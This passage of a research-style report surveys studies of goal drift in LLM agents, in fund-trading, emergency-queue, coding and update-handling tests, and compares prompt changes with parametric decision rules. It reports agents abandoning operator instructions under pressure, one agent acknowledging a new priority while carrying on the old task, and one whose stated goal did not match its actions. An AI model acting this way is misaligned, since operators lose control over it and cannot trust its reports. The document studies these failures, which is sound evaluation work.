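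Arike and colleagues had already investigated why history has this effect. To test whether the agent drifts because the system prompt ends up too far back in the text, they replaced its earlier work with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the distance the same, yet most drift scores fell sharply, which suggests that distance alone does not explain the drift. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier turns. However, an agent that copies nonsense cannot place orders, so it scores maximum drift without pursuing any other goal. This weakens the second result, which the researchers call only suggestive.

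A model that holds one goal under pressure may abandon another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents 12 requests in a row, with a system prompt that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the prompt required the agent to reuse a stored login check for speed instead of verifying users again before sensitive operations. The code included comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the first request but in all ten by the ninth, although it had resisted 30 steps of pressure in the fund. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run.

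Agents in that study were generally more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Grok was an exception because it stopped protecting privacy under pressure. An operator whose instruction conflicts with a model's training should test whether the model follows it over many steps, because checking only the first few would have missed GPT-5 mini's drift.

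Later models follow an assigned goal well when nothing conflicts with it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours and around a thousand model calls building browser games. On large tasks, a language model judged that GPT-6.1 Sol's work served the assigned goal in 100% of samples from the last quarter of the run, although only 91.4% followed the agent's initial plan. Most departures from the plan were additions approved after the agent wrote it, so they were not drift.

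When a program shortens the history of a long run to make room, it can also delete the goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this from a case in which the goal is still in the text but the model no longer connects it to the right object. Inserting the goal again at every step fixes only the first problem.

### A planned switch

Menon and colleagues tested a planned switch by telling agents to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then to maximise profit. The agents had to monitor the total themselves. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second lasted ten.

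The newer models consistently recognised that the second phase had begun, but after 32 steps Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had substantial drift. GPT-4o-mini did not consistently recognise the new phase, and in one run it was still buying low-emission shares two steps after the switch. When the models took over a 32-step run from GPT-4o-mini, ten steps after the switch it had missed, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten more steps. The others typically spent each new budget on profitable shares but kept the shares already held.

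In one transcript, Qwen stated that it was in the profit phase and called two low-emission holdings "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". The system prompt had told it to use the entire budget, including earlier investments. A tester who asked Qwen for its current goal would have received the right answer, even though Qwen had not sold the holdings.

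Arike and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when the objective changed from making profit to reducing emissions. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, even though the prompt told agents to sell high-emission shares in the second phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only a little through inaction in the hardest conditions.

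Longer first phases led to more drift in both studies, partly because the drift score rises with the length of the first phase even when the agent makes the same mistake. Suppose the fund receives the same budget every quarter and prices stay constant. An agent that invests new money correctly for ten quarters but sells none of the shares it bought in the previous 16 ends with 16/26, or 62%, of the fund in the wrong shares. If the first phase lasts 32 quarters, the same mistake leaves 32/42, or 76%, in the wrong shares.

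A second task produced less drift. Agents ordered an emergency-room queue and were told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. They were under pressure from messages about deaths and bad publicity to order patients by medical need instead. Drift here is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient comes first. If the queue runs insured, uninsured, insured, uninsured, one of the four such pairs is in the wrong order and the score is 0.25.

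With five seeds per experiment, most newer models resisted the pressure, except Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. When the newer models took over GPT-4o-mini's run after a planned switch, all but Qwen and Gemini without thinking recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Patients also leave the queue over time, while shares stay in the fund until someone sells them, and the agent saw the current time at each step, so it could easily tell when to switch. In this task, an agent with low drift is following a rule that many people would want it to question.

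For a planned switch, an operator can have a program check whether emissions have fallen below a threshold and then replace the instruction or setting, instead of relying on the model to notice. That would have helped GPT-4o-mini, which missed the switch, but not the models that noticed it but kept the old shares.

### Rewriting the instructions midway

For the third case, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps. They then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions, without adding a message to announce the change, and ran ten more steps. They counted a run as a success if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten steps exceeded 0.8.

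A separate test kept the profit goal in the system prompt and began with a user message asking for low emissions. A run counted as following the system prompt if average drift stayed below 0.2.

| Model | After an edit to the system prompt | When a user message contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
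| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Mostly adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt more often than without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking | Kept the old goal | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPTs |

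In the first test, successful agents changed course completely. With equal budgets and constant prices, an agent that redirected only its new money would have had 40% of the fund in low-emission shares after ten steps, and an average of 25% over the whole period. To pass 80%, it had to sell most of its old holdings. Intermediate results were very rare, so the failures were also clear-cut.

Qwen obeyed the system prompt fairly well at the start of a run, but ignored a change made to it after 15 steps. Gemini did the reverse. Testing which instruction a model prioritises therefore cannot replace testing a change midway through a run. The results also suggest that the best place for a new objective depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking might have responded better to a user message than to an edited system prompt, while GPT-5.1 would probably have ignored the message. The researchers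 did not test a user message midway through a run, and the only edit they tested changed the objective from profit to emissions.

A silent edit also makes the history misleading. After the change, Claude with thinking wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and sold its high-emission shares. It had followed its instructions for 15 steps, but the text it now received contained no record of the old goal. Someone who later read that agent's account could mistake legitimate trades for errors. A dated announcement of the change would avoid this, and so would a new conversation that opens with the current goal and a list of holdings. A new conversation would also remove the past replies, whose pattern agents tend to copy.

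One weakness of announcing a change is that the old value stays in the text. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models could report a setting after the user had updated it. In one example, the user changed a music preference from folk to classical and later set a diet. When asked for the current music genre, the model answered "pescatarian". An agent that receives "risk tolerance 0.3" and later "risk tolerance 0.6" could similarly apply the wrong number.

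Updates can also arrive while an agent is working on something else. In a purchasing task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is partway through a request. A further correction then changes the spending limit and the choice of suppliers.

An agent can succeed by the end of a run even if it responds slowly to such updates. In *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), a robot that was putting soup in place was told to place cream cheese instead. It succeeded in 4 of 15 runs within 300 actions and in all 15 within 600, but in every run it finished placing the soup first. An agent that bought shares the user no longer wanted before turning to its new goal would look equally successful by the end. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) addresses this problem in web tasks by recording success against the number of actions since the update.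 It also scores runs in which the agent never received the update against the final request. When users only withdrew part of a request, these runs did fairly well, so the success rate alone would have overstated how much the agents that received the update adapted to it.

A change of objective also has to reach everything the agent has already started. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents repairing a water network when the priority changes to delivering bottled water. One replies "Understood" but carries on with the repair, while the other carries on because it never receives the message. Only the first has failed to follow an instruction. In a small experiment, forcing an agent to pass on pending notices before doing its own work raised completion from one of four test settings to all four.

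Some failures after a mid-run change may be unrelated to the objective. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) kept the goal of a grid game constant but changed its conditions during play. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models won at most half of the games at any grid size. Tests that rewrite the objective mid-run therefore need comparison runs that start with the new objective.

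### Putting a new number into the rule

With a decision rule, the operator changes a parameter, and the new value replaces the old one at the next decision. The formula has no past replies to copy. The holdings from earlier decisions remain, though, and whether the rule corrects them depends on what it calculates.

A target rule calculates the position the agent should hold, then trades the difference between that and the current position. The mean-variance formula described earlier, w* = R/(γσ²), can be used this way. An order-scaling rule calculates only the size of the next trade. SUM, the simulator that Cao and colleagues built, uses this kind of rule for its private investors.

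Suppose an agent has 44% of its account in one stock, and the operator triples its risk aversion γ. Under the target rule, the target position falls to a third, about 15%, so the agent immediately sells shares worth 29% of the account. Under the order-scaling rule, raising γ from 0.04 to 0.12 cuts the daily purchase of a SUM value investor with an expected return of 1% from 14.7% to 5.0% of wealth. If the forecast and prices stay the same, the percentage of the account invested changes as follows.

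| Decisions after the change | Target rule, new γ | Order-scaling rule, new γ | Order-scaling rule, old γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 54% | 73% |
| 3 | 15% | 59% | 88% |

The order-scaling rule applies the new setting exactly at every step, yet the agent becomes more exposed after the operator asks for caution. This happens because the cautious setting also slows sales when the forecast turns negative.

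The models that put new money into shares that suited the new goal but kept the old ones behaved much like this rule, so most of their portfolio still reflected the previous goal. An operator can prompt a model to sell the old shares, but Qwen's transcript shows that the model may not do it, whereas with a target rule the sale follows from the formula.

Target rules can also cause problems. Selling 29% of the account at once could lower the price, and small changes in the forecast would cause constant trading. The operator can spread large adjustments over several days and ignore small ones. No rule can reverse certain actions, such as sending an email.

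Other parametric controls do less to limit the influence of earlier turns. An operator can change the steering strength or temperature between two requests, but the model still reads its earlier replies and may copy them.

None of the experiments described here made the same change midway through a run both by prompt and by parameter. Cao and colleagues compared written profiles with a parameter only for single decisions, and Menon and colleagues changed only text. A direct comparison would start two agents with the same account and market, change one agent's risk profile through its prompt and the other's through a parameter, and count how many decisions each took to reach the intended exposure.

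### A year of trading

Cao and colleagues also ran 1,000 private investors through all of 2025, each with its own starting value of γ. The correlation between γ and an investor's return was only −0.081, so differences in γ accounted for less than 1% of the variation in returns. The quintile of investors with the lowest γ gained 101.0% on average, and the other four, in order of increasing γ, gained 88.5%, 90.6%, 89.9% and 87.2%. Among momentum investors, the correlation was stronger, at −0.326.

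The same parameter had ordered trade sizes perfectly in the single-decision test. The two results are compatible because a return also depends on whether the trade was right. Suppose bold investors put 50% of their wealth in shares and cautious ones 25%. If half of each group picks a share that rises by 10% and the other half one that falls by 10%, the bold investors gain or lose 5% and the cautious ones 2.5%. Both groups have an average return of zero, so γ has no correlation with returns even though it sets every position exactly. Its effect does appear in the spread of returns and in the largest loss.

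Over a year, other differences add up. Investors start with different holdings, misread the news by different amounts and trade at prices that depend on everyone's orders. Cautious investors can also build up large positions in small steps over many days. An operator who wants to limit losses over a year therefore has to measure them over complete runs, and may need a limit on total exposure as well as a risk parameter.

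### Objectives that the rule has no term for

Raising γ makes an agent more cautious, but no value of γ makes it aim to reduce emissions, because the mean-variance formula contains only an expected return, a variance and an attitude to risk. An operator who uses a rule has to build a new one to add that goal. With prompts, the operator can write "minimise the emissions of the portfolio" and have the agent working on the new goal at the next step, as the GPT and Gemini models did.

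The new rule could subtract a penalty for emissions:

U(w) = wR − (γ/2)w²σ² − κwE

where E is the company's emissions per unit of investment and κ is the weight the operator gives them. Setting the slope to zero gives w* = (R − κE)/(γσ²). With R at 5%, γ at 5 and σ² at 0.04, the best position without the penalty is 25% of the account. If E is 2 and κ is 0.01, it falls to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.2, or 15%.

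The formula is easy to write, but the operator also needs emissions data for every company, a defensible value for κ and a new round of tests. Once the term exists, the operator can change κ during a run, and setting it to zero restores the old rule. It is therefore useful to include terms for foreseeable objectives before the run starts, even with a weight of zero. The operator will still have to introduce an unforeseen objective through the prompt first, and should then check the agent's existing holdings as well as its new orders.
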